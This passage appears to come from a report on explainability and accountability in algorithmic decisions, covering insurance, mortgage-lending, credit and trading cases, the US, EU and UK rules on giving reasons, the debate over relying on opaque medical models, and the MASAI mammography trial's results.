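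The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate also comes from the lawsuit. According to the complaint, about 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. That is about 20 appeals and 18 reversals for every 10,000 refusals. The other 9,980 could include many more errors or very few, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

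High reversal rates are also common across Medicare Advantage. In 2023, insurers refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorization (approval before treatment). Patients appealed about 12% of these refusals and won more than 80% of the time. Not all of these refusals are like those in the lawsuit, but the comparison suggests that the low appeal rate in the lawsuit is more unusual than the high success rate. If the complaint's figure is right, very few patients used the one procedure that was correcting mistakes. Many of the others were probably too ill to fight the decision.

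An explanation might have helped some of the people involved. If Lokken's family had been told that the estimate came from patients with a similar fracture, they could have pointed out any complications that slowed Lokken's recovery. An explanation would have helped staff less, because they could already compare the estimate with the doctor's opinion but were under pressure to keep to the estimate. The company should also have recognized from the reversals that something was wrong, however the tool calculated its estimates.

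No court has decided whether the allegations are true. According to Potter, by late September 2026 the suit had survived a major challenge and UnitedHealth had been forced to hand over internal information. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action. A separate suit against Cigna alleges that company doctors used a system called PxDx to refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. At that speed, a doctor's signature would not show that the doctor had considered the case.

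### Zillow's offers for homes

Zillow, best known for its property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. It used algorithms to estimate what each home was worth and how its value would change before resale. At first, a pricing expert adjusted the estimate before Zillow made an offer. In February 2021, Zillow launched a programme in some markets to make initial offers without the expert.

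That autumn, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about 25% of its workforce. The homes division had lost $422 million before tax in three months, including a $304 million write-down on homes Zillow had bought for more than it now expected to get back. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Chief executive Rich Barton blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

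Investors who sued Zillow gave a different account. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), a ruling by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarizes their allegations, which the court had to accept as true at that stage. According to the investors, Barton wanted Zillow to buy and sell 5,000 homes a month, and by mid-2021 it was falling behind. Under a plan called Project Ketchup, the company allegedly added "overlays" that pushed its offers well above the prices suggested by both the algorithm and its pricing analysts. Offers allegedly rose by an average of 4% to 8% between about June and August 2021.

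On a $400,000 home, the overlays added $16,000 to $32,000. Zillow aimed to keep its average profit or loss per home within 2% of the price, or $8,000 on that home. The overlays were therefore at least twice the planned margin.

Higher offers could have been reasonable if the algorithm was lagging behind a rising market, as Zillow believed. But in June 2021 the company also updated the algorithm to react faster to the market, so it may have corrected for the same lag twice. Zillow is also said to have used the overlays to raise its prices across all markets, whereas the loan officers and evaluators who improved on their models did so by changing the right cases.

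A good algorithm could have lost money here too, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose half of all offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, so the average error is zero. If sellers accept 80% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, the company overpays by an average of 3% on the homes it buys, and an accuracy test on all homes would not show this loss.

If the investors are right, Zillow lost money largely because managers overruled the model, and explaining the model's estimates would not have prevented the losses, because the managers who ordered the overlays knew that their analysts had recommended lower prices. If Barton is right, the main problem was that nobody could make the forecast reliably, and listing the inputs behind each estimate would not have made it more reliable.

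A court will probably not decide the dispute. In December 2022, the judge allowed most of the investors' claims to go ahead, finding only that they were plausible. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal on October 5, 2026 (*Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger*, 2026). Weeks later, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to end the suit, according to Law360's *Zillow To Pay $212M To Exit Investors' Home-Flipping Suit*.

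### A student lender's scorecard

Earnest, a US company that makes and refinances student loans, used models to recommend whether to approve applicants and what interest rate to offer. Its underwriters could override the recommendations. The Massachusetts attorney general investigated the company and settled with it in July 2025. The attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations, which Earnest denies.

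Earnest's model for refinancing was a simple scorecard, with variables and weights that people had chosen by hand. Until September 2017, one of the variables was the average default rate among former students of the applicant's university or college. Two people with the same income, debts and payment record could get different scores because of how other students had repaid their loans. The attorney general alleges that this variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants, and that Earnest never tested its models for such effects.

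Earnest also allegedly designed a later model, for new student loans, partly or entirely to reproduce decisions made under the earlier system. Those decisions included the judgements of its underwriters, who until 2018 could depart from the earlier model without recording why. Some underwriters worried in internal messages about colleagues misapplying adjustments. A model trained to copy such decisions can be highly accurate, measured by how closely it matches them, while repeating the underwriters' mistakes.

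Applicants would have found it hard to detect any of this, because the reasons Earnest gave them were sometimes wrong. US lenders must tell people why they have refused them credit. Earnest's staff chose the reasons from a drop-down menu that at times left out educational variables, including the school's default rate. When the true reason was missing, they allegedly picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why Earnest had declined the application, but could not see what the underwriting model had done.

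An accurate explanation could have exposed the fault in this case. An applicant told "other students from your college have defaulted" would have had an obvious reason to complain. Earnest's staff had chosen the variable, so they did not need an explanation to know it was there. To learn how it affected different racial groups, the company would have had to compare the groups' results.

The documented harm is limited to this pattern of outcomes, and the settlement does not give the number of people affected or the amount they lost. Earnest paid the state $2.5 million and must test its models for unfair effects every year. It must also stop using the default-rate variable and a rule that automatically refused applicants without at least a green card, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025).

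### Hidden changes to investment models

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, uses models to predict how securities will perform and trades for its clients based on the forecasts. In September 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of investment firms, charged a former employee with secretly altering at least 14 of these models between November 2021 and August 2023 (SEC, *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). Prosecutors announced criminal charges the same day.

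The developer allegedly told the firm that the models produced original forecasts, when the changes had made them largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. The developer reportedly earned millions of dollars in extra pay as a result. The firm then bought and sold securities in amounts it had not intended, and some clients lost at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid.

Copied forecasts are dangerous because a firm may mistake them for independent agreement. Suppose a firm averages ten forecasts with equally large errors that it believes are independent. If five are copies of a sixth and the rest are independent, the copied forecast has 60% of the weight instead of 10%, and the typical error of the average is twice as large as the firm expects.

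Explaining a single forecast might not have revealed the copying, because the reasons could look sensible in every model. The firm could have checked whether supposedly different models kept making the same predictions. It could also have required a second person to approve any change, which nobody would have needed to understand the forecasts to do.

The SEC also brought a separate case against Two Sigma for leaving its models vulnerable, which the firm settled. InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M* reports the penalty and the SEC's criticism that "doing nothing for years is not the answer". Two Sigma replied that it had reported the problem itself in 2023 and promptly compensated clients. If it had known of the weaknesses for four years by then, it knew well before the developer's alleged changes began. The SEC's claims against the developer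 were allegations when it filed them.

### Apple Card

The Apple Card controversy began in November 2019, when a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference, and the entrepreneur blamed sex discrimination by a "black box" algorithm. Other customers, including a co-founder of Apple, reported similar experiences.

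The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination, or of neutral policies that unlawfully disadvantaged women.

The model was opaque to customers and to the agents who dealt with them, but the bank could explain its decisions when a regulator asked. For every person who had complained to the regulator, the bank identified the factors responsible, such as credit score, income, debts and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

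The regulator did find fault with the bank's customer service. The law required reasons only when a lender refused credit, so people who received a low limit were not entitled to any. They also had to wait six months to appeal. Soon after the complaints, the bank dropped the six-month wait and raised the limits of the two women in the most prominent cases to match their husbands'. Faster appeals and a short list of reasons might have prevented much of the dispute.

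The findings do not show that women had equal access to credit, because comparing men and women with the same credit history leaves out any unfairness that shaped that history. If only the husband's name is on a couple's mortgage, the wife may have less credit history and a lower limit, and the comparison would treat that difference as legitimate. The New York State Department of Financial Services similarly called unequal access to credit a systemic problem that its investigation did not disprove.

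### What caused the harm

The table gives the main cause in each of the six cases of harm or alleged harm, and what the people involved already knew.

| Case | Basis for the facts | Main cause | Evidence people already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Research | Poor performance at new hospitals | Little, where hospitals had not tested it |
| Extra care | Research | Wrong target | The data, but no comparison of patients by race |
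| nH Predict | Unproven allegations | Pressure on staff to follow the estimate | Successful appeals |
| Zillow | Company accounts; allegations, since settled | Pressure to buy more homes | Lower prices from its own analysts |
| Earnest | Allegations, settled and denied | Untested variable; false reasons for refusals | Staff knew that some reasons were false |
| Two Sigma | Settlement by the firm; allegations against an employee | Unreviewed changes | Known weaknesses, for four years |

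Some cases belong under more than one cause. Earnest's later model may also have had the wrong target, since it copied past decisions instead of predicting repayment. Pay and performance targets also pushed naviHealth's staff to keep to the estimates and Zillow's managers to raise their offers, and gave the developer at Two Sigma a reason to pass off copies as original work.

More freedom for staff to override the models would not have been enough to fix these problems. It might have helped at naviHealth, but Earnest's underwriters already had that freedom and allegedly used it inconsistently. They kept no record of their reasons, so the company could not check whether the overrides improved its decisions.

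Errors lasted longer because the ways to appeal them were weak. Patients rarely challenged nH Predict's estimates, and Earnest's applicants could not effectively dispute a decision if they had been given the wrong reason for it. Appealing was even harder for patients whom the extra-care algorithm did not select for help, because they received no refusal that they could challenge.

Opacity was not the main cause in any of the six cases. It directly contributed to one, because some of Earnest's staff had to explain refusals without being able to see why the model had declined the applicant. Secrecy may have delayed the discovery of problems in others, since outsiders could not freely examine Epic's proprietary model and the developer at Two Sigma allegedly hid the changes. But the two models with the simplest known structure, Epic's first version and Earnest's scorecard, still went wrong.

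In four of the six cases, people apparently had evidence of a problem and did not act on it, or acted too late. A regulator has completed an action against the firm for this failure in the Two Sigma case, but in the other three the failure is only alleged. In the remaining two cases, the data needed to find the fault existed, but the organizations using the models had often not run the test that would have revealed it.

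These counts probably understate the role of opacity. The cases became known because outsiders could compare outcomes, obtain documents or add up losses. If an error can be found only by examining a model's internal workings, its users may never discover it, and there would then be no lawsuit or study to report.

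## What must be explained to patients and borrowers

A US lender that refuses someone a loan must give its reasons if the applicant asks for them, but a doctor who uses an AI system to read a scan has no general duty to tell the patient how the system reached its answer. The lender is deciding whether to do business with the applicant, who may need the reasons to correct a false record, pay off a debt or complain of discrimination. The doctor is acting for the patient and owes the patient competent care. Before treatment, the doctor must also obtain informed consent by explaining the treatment's risks, benefits and alternatives, but this does not normally include explaining how the doctor's software works.

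The explanation a person is owed depends more on the kind of decision than on the sector. A patient whose health insurer refuses to pay for treatment is in much the same position as a borrower who is refused a loan, and US rules entitle both to specific reasons.

Under other rules, explanations go to the professional who uses the model. A doctor or loan officer needs reasons that help them judge whether to follow an output, such as how the model performed on similar people and which facts it lacked, while the person affected needs reasons they can act on. "You use too much of your available credit" may help a borrower, but it doesn't help a loan officer judge whether the model works for shop owners with seasonal incomes.

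### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice that either states the reasons or tells the applicant how to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies the Act through Regulation B, which appears with its official interpretations in *Part 1002*. Under these rules, the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. The lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or of a qualifying score.

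The reasons can still be brief. According to the interpretations, giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender can list a factor such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted. But the lender must have actually used the factors it names. In an example from CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, last checked for updates in August 2026, a lender that considers references only from banks must write "insufficient bank references", even if the closest reason on the sample form is "insufficient credit references".

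A lender that uses a scoring system has to work out which factors lowered the applicant's score most. The interpretations describe two acceptable methods and allow others that give similar results. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who narrowly passed or the average for all applicants. The two methods can identify different factors, as this invented scorecard with a pass mark of 200 shows.

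| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Share of available credit used | 25 | 55 | 50 |
| Missed payments | 60 | 65 | 80 |
| Income | 50 | 40 | 55 |
| Total | 165 | 205 | 245 |

The applicant lost the most points on the share of credit used when compared with people who just passed, and on length of credit history when compared with all applicants. Either method is lawful, but the first is more useful to the applicant because paying down a card is quicker than building a longer history.

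A lender that uses boosted trees or a neural network may use feature attributions such as Shapley values instead. The choice of a "typical" borrower then matters in the same way as the choice of comparison group in the table. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) warned that such methods only approximate the model. Lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models.

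The bureau's main point in that circular was that lenders must give accurate, specific reasons however complex their models are. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders can't pick the closest reason on the sample form if that reason doesn't fit. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025).

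The withdrawal did not change lenders' legal duties. The circulars interpreted the Act and Regulation B, which make no exception for complex models. The warning about the sample form is in the regulation. NCLC (2025), a consumer law organization, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in lawsuits. But the bureau no longer explicitly states that opacity is no excuse, and some lenders may take the duty less seriously.

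*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit over other parts of Regulation B, where the bureau removed or narrowed three long-standing protections. The bureau's November 2025 proposal included ending liability for policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Individual notices can't replace this protection, because the reasons given to one applicant don't show how a factor affects different groups.

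An applicant's other rights can depend on where the lender got its data, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains. If a credit reporting agency supplied a rent record, for example, the lender must name the agency, and the applicant can dispute the record with it.

Colorado will go further from January 1, 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. The state has also adopted rules covering loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

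### What banks should know about their own models

Bank regulators also want banks to understand the models they use. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies advise banks to compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes and to have the model challenged by independent experts with enough influence to force changes.

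The agencies do not ask banks to use interpretable models. If a bank can't easily assess the theory behind a model, it can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. A bank that buys a model should learn about its design, data and performance, even if the seller keeps the code secret.

This guidance is not binding. The agencies will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI, so it does not cover a language model that a bank uses to write its reasons for refusing credit. But Regulation B still applies to those reasons.

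KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative AI. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) reports that state regulators have told banks how examiners may assess AI, including generative AI.

### Medical software that doctors can check

In US medicine, an explanation can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product at all. Software for diagnosis or treatment normally counts as a medical device, and its maker may need the FDA's permission to sell it. In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions:

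- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of the recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them.

AI software that scores mammograms fails the first condition because it analyses images, however clear its explanations are. Its maker must satisfy the FDA, which can accept an opaque model on evidence of its performance, so doctors can legally use opaque models. Developers of software that does not analyse images or signals can often choose between making its advice checkable and complying with device regulation.

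The FDA (2026) says that, for an independent review, doctors should know what information the software used, how its developers built and tested it, and whether any of the patient's data were missing. This applies even if the software is complex or proprietary.

In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up care after a mammogram, using the radiologist's report and the patient's record. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It still counts as a device, because the doctor can't tell what information it considered, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the advice.

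The FDA revised its guidance on January 6, 2026 and made a small correction on January 29. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer a list of options to qualify for the exemption. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Small differences in what software does can still change how the FDA treats it, as these examples from the guidance show.

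| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from blood pressure, smoking and other data | Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a report from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image itself |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |

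The first and last rows differ in urgency. The FDA says that a doctor who must act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the software's advice, and that automation bias increases in urgent situations. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis therefore counts as a device, even if it gives its reasons.

The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not explained when a decision is time-critical or when only one recommendation is appropriate. The agency also did not directly address how AI products could meet the conditions.

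*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA plans to finalize guidance on AI devices and draft advice on generative AI over the coming year. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want the agency to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate these tools. If they are right, doctors may also struggle to evaluate the software that Congress exempted on the assumption that doctors could evaluate it.

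### Insurers' coverage decisions

Health insurers face different rules because they decide what to pay for. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, told Medicare Advantage insurers that they could use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient would need care, but had to base coverage decisions on each patient's own circumstances. If an insurer refuses coverage on medical grounds, a doctor or other suitable professional must review the refusal, and the insurer must give the patient specific reasons.

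Since January 2025, California has had similar requirements for the health plans it regulates. Only a doctor or other qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and an AI tool may not base its output solely on group data. An estimate based on similar past patients would therefore also have to take into account the current patient's medical history.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

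Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a significant decision that a computer makes without human involvement. In most such cases, they can also contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Otherwise, a scoring company could have avoided the duty to explain by leaving the final decision to its client.

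In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered how much a credit-scoring company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which did not fit the refusal. It withheld further details, citing trade secrets.

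An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman who was scored should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The CJEU instead ruled that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. Sending a complex formula or describing every step does not meet this standard, but the company must still explain its procedure even if it is complex.

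The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 15%, and the applicant from the earlier example, with a low income and high debts, has a predicted risk of 30%. Typical debts would have lowered that risk to 14%, enough for approval, while a typical income would have lowered it only to 20%. A US notice could list both factors without revealing this difference.

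A company also can't refuse all explanation by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person should see. This lets an independent body check an explanation without making the model public.

The GDPR right generally does not apply when a person makes the decision. A lender might therefore try to avoid it by appointing a reviewer who approves almost every recommendation, although the 2023 ruling makes this harder.

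The EU's AI Act partly fills the gap. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness and many AI medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Under Article 86, people seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in it and the decision's main elements. This right applies even if a human made the final decision. It covers credit scoring but not most medical devices, so EU law also gives borrowers a stronger right to reasons than it gives patients.

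The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### The UK's general consumer duties

The rules of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) do not directly address the explainability of AI, as FCA researchers noted in February 2025. The FCA instead applies its general Consumer Duty, which requires firms to give customers the information they need to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. Where appropriate, firms must also test whether their communications work. A UK firm may therefore have to find out whether customers understand what it tells them, whereas a US lender can comply with Regulation B by sending accurate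 reasons that few applicants understand. UK data protection law separately gives people rights over automated decisions.

### Whether reviewers and reasons catch errors

Many of these rules depend on a person noticing the model's mistakes. The FDA emphasizes giving that person enough time, and the AI Act relies partly on training and awareness of automation bias. The physicians in Qazi's 2025 trial had both time and training, but they still scored lower when the model's advice contained planted errors. Doctors at a hospital that provides both could therefore still follow bad advice.

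Reviewers may do better if they have information the model lacks. The microlending evaluators with rich information about borrowers did. The insurance rules come closest to requiring this, since the insurer must consider the individual patient's circumstances. But reviewers also need the freedom to disagree with the model, which naviHealth's staff allegedly lacked.

Stated reasons help people catch some errors more than others. Participants in the FCA experiment were much better at noticing a false record than at questioning the algorithm's logic. Those who learned more about the algorithm were 16 to 18 percentage points more likely to identify its most important factor than those who saw only the data. But only 34% of those who saw its exact rule understood that it flagged risky applicants for manual review, compared with 46% of those who saw the data alone.

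These participants also had advantages that most applicants lack. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for correct answers. A refused applicant may get only a letter with a few short reasons.

Anyone who spots a mistake must then challenge it. If people who were wrongly refused appealed at the 12% rate seen in Medicare Advantage and always won, 88 of every 100 wrongful refusals would still stand.

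### Contesting decisions and holding lenders to account

Regulators and courts have other grounds for requiring reasons. The CJEU held that people can't fully use their right to contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. They may want to contest a decision even if the prediction behind it was accurate. Someone refused a loan because of their college's default rate could accept that the rate predicts defaults but still object to being judged by other students' debts, and making the model more accurate would not resolve that objection.

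Having to give reasons can also influence how lenders design their models. A lender might drop a variable if it would have to admit to using it in a refusal letter. In the Apple Card case, the bank could identify the factors behind each decision, which let the regulator investigate individual complaints.

Even a low rate of complaints can expose a widespread fault. If 10,000 people are refused because of the same unfair variable and only 0.2% complain, the same share that allegedly appealed nH Predict's estimates, the regulator still receives 20 complaints. Those complaints may directly correct only 20 decisions, but if all 20 people cite the same variable, the regulator has good reason to examine the model.

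This works only if the reasons are true. If staff choose a plausible reason from a menu, as Earnest's allegedly did, the complaints will be about the wrong variable. Applicants usually can't detect this from a letter, but a regulator or court can if it obtains details of the model and compares them with the stated reasons.

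## When reliance without an explanation is justified

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used these examples to argue that doctors may also rely on an opaque model if tests show that it works. His critics reply that accuracy in a test does not guarantee better care, and that some people are owed reasons even when the model is right.

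### The argument from tested reliability

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. An engineer can explain why a bridge will hold because the theory behind it is nearly complete, whereas medical theories are patchy and often wrong. Surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomies for decades, on the theory that removing more tissue would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. A plausible explanation can therefore be weaker evidence than a good trial. Experienced doctors also make many judgements they can't fully explain.

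Choosing a less accurate model for its simplicity harms patients if that model misses more disease. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes London, who calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" when there is no evidence of an offsetting benefit.

London thinks hospitals should use an accurate model only for the task on which researchers have tested it, and that trials should compare it with standard care. He therefore thinks it would have been a mistake to base admissions on the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective, because nobody had validated it for that decision.

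Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base a similar argument on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A nurse can justifiably believe a thermometer's reading without knowing how the thermometer works. For a model, the evidence of reliability includes technical checks, tests of whether small changes in the input distort the result, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

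Durán and Jongsma distinguish believing a result from acting on it. If an AI system is reliable, a doctor may be justified in believing its estimate that a patient has a 70% chance of dying within a year, but that reliability does not settle whether to offer surgery.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Regulators usually approve a new drug because patients who took it in trials did better than those who did not. Few AI models have passed such a test. Babic, Gerke and colleagues noted in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that most AI devices had reached the US market by showing "substantial equivalence" to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. In principle, the same kind of evidence that supports a drug can justify using an opaque model, but many of the models hospitals had bought by then lacked it. Babic and colleagues want regulators to require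 more trials of high-risk devices and not to insist on explanations.

A successful trial at one hospital is also better evidence that a drug will work at other hospitals than that a model will. A tablet has the same ingredients everywhere, while a model's inputs depend on local scanners, record-keeping and patients. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, performed very differently from one hospital to another.

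Finally, even when a drug's mechanism is unclear, doctors know its dose, its side effects and who should not take it. A hospital can ask for similar information about a model, such as which patients its developers tested it on and where it failed, and the developers can provide this without explaining individual outputs.

### Accuracy and the behaviour of users

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate model can lead to better care if doctors use it more effectively. Suppose doctors are right in 80% of cases on their own, an opaque model in 92% and an interpretable one in 89%. If doctors follow the opaque model in a random half of cases and their own judgement in the rest, they will be right 86% of the time. If they follow the interpretable model in a random 90% of cases, they will be right about 88% of the time. They will do better with the opaque model only if they follow it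 in more than about 68% of cases.

This shows that the more accurate model can lead to worse results for patients, but not that it usually does. Hatherley and colleagues point out that opacity can put people off. But radiologists with clot-detection software were soon rejecting few of its alarms, and people in Bell and colleagues' surveys found interpretable models more confusing. To settle the question for a particular hospital, researchers would have to give doctors both models and compare the results for patients. London's position also implies that this trial is needed, so the two sides disagree mainly about which model to prefer until someone runs the trial.

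### Unusual cases, patients' values and fair procedures

An explanation may help a doctor notice that a model does not suit an unusual patient. Knowing how a drug works can help in a similar way. A doctor who knows that the kidneys remove a drug from the body can lower the dose for a patient with kidney failure, even if the trials excluded such patients. But the doctor has to spot the problem from the explanation, and clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment gained little from heat maps that could have exposed a biased model. A direct warning that the model was trained on few similar patients might work better.

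In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) argues that validation is not enough when doctor and patient decide together. In one of Holm's examples, a system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor knows the system is accurate but can't tell her why it recommends this operation over the alternatives.

Much of what a patient needs when choosing between operations is information about outcomes. If an AI system estimated a 95% chance of survival with the larger operation and 94% with the smaller one, she could decide whether the extra percentage point was worth the larger operation. If it only recommended an operation, someone would already have decided how much weight to give survival, and she couldn't see that choice. A validated but opaque model could give her separate estimates for each option and let her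 weigh them. She would still have reason to ask for an explanation if the estimates differed greatly from the results of published trials.

The comparison with drugs is weakest when a model decides who gets something scarce. Babic and colleagues imagine using a system's predictions of kidney damage to decide who is eligible for a limited number of dialysis machines. They would use an interpretable model from the start, even if it were less accurate, and call the lost accuracy "the price we pay for procedural fairness". In *"Just" accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) make a similar case directly against London. They accept that accuracy helps a hospital do the most good with limited resources, but argue that a fair procedure also requires transparency, accountability and protection against bias.

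If 80 patients would survive when an opaque model allocated the machines, but only 77 when an interpretable one did, then choosing the interpretable model so that others could inspect the procedure would lead to three more deaths. Nearly all members of the British citizens' juries chose the opaque system for matching kidneys to patients. But none of them was a patient the system had passed over, and a majority's preference does not show that the procedure is fair to that patient.

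A hospital can reduce the conflict by publishing its rule for ranking patients and using an opaque model only to predict each patient's gain. The rule might put the patient with the largest expected gain first and use waiting time to break ties. Patients could then challenge the rule and correct their records, but they could not check how the model estimated their gain.

### What strong evidence looks like

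The MASAI trial of AI-supported mammography is close to the kind of evidence that London asks for. Before that trial, the case for such software relied heavily on studies of stored images. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a review in which AI had a pooled AUC of 0.87 on digital mammograms in reader studies, compared with 0.81 for radiologists. When researchers compared AI with radiologists' original readings of ordinary screening exams, the two performed about equally well.

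In the trial reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), commercial software gave each exam in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every exam without AI. The sixteen radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's exams to read.

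The radiologists saw the score before they looked at the images. For exams that scored 8 or more, the software could also mark suspicious areas and score each one, but radiologists were supposed to finish their own reading before turning these marks on. The marks didn't explain why an area was suspicious. Radiologists could therefore partly check the opaque model's output, and the trial can't show how well the score would have worked without the marks.

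*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, including cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
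| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers than those following the standard procedure, with seven more false alarms and 48,444 fewer readings. The main question was whether fewer readings would mean more missed cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out a 20% increase in cancers diagnosed between screenings. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the procedure passed. The trial did not prove a reduction, because the interval includes 1.

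The rates imply about 82 cancers between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Adding those found at screening gives 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have made the true numbers about equal, so most of the 65 extra cancers probably would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm, which would make their treatment unnecessary.

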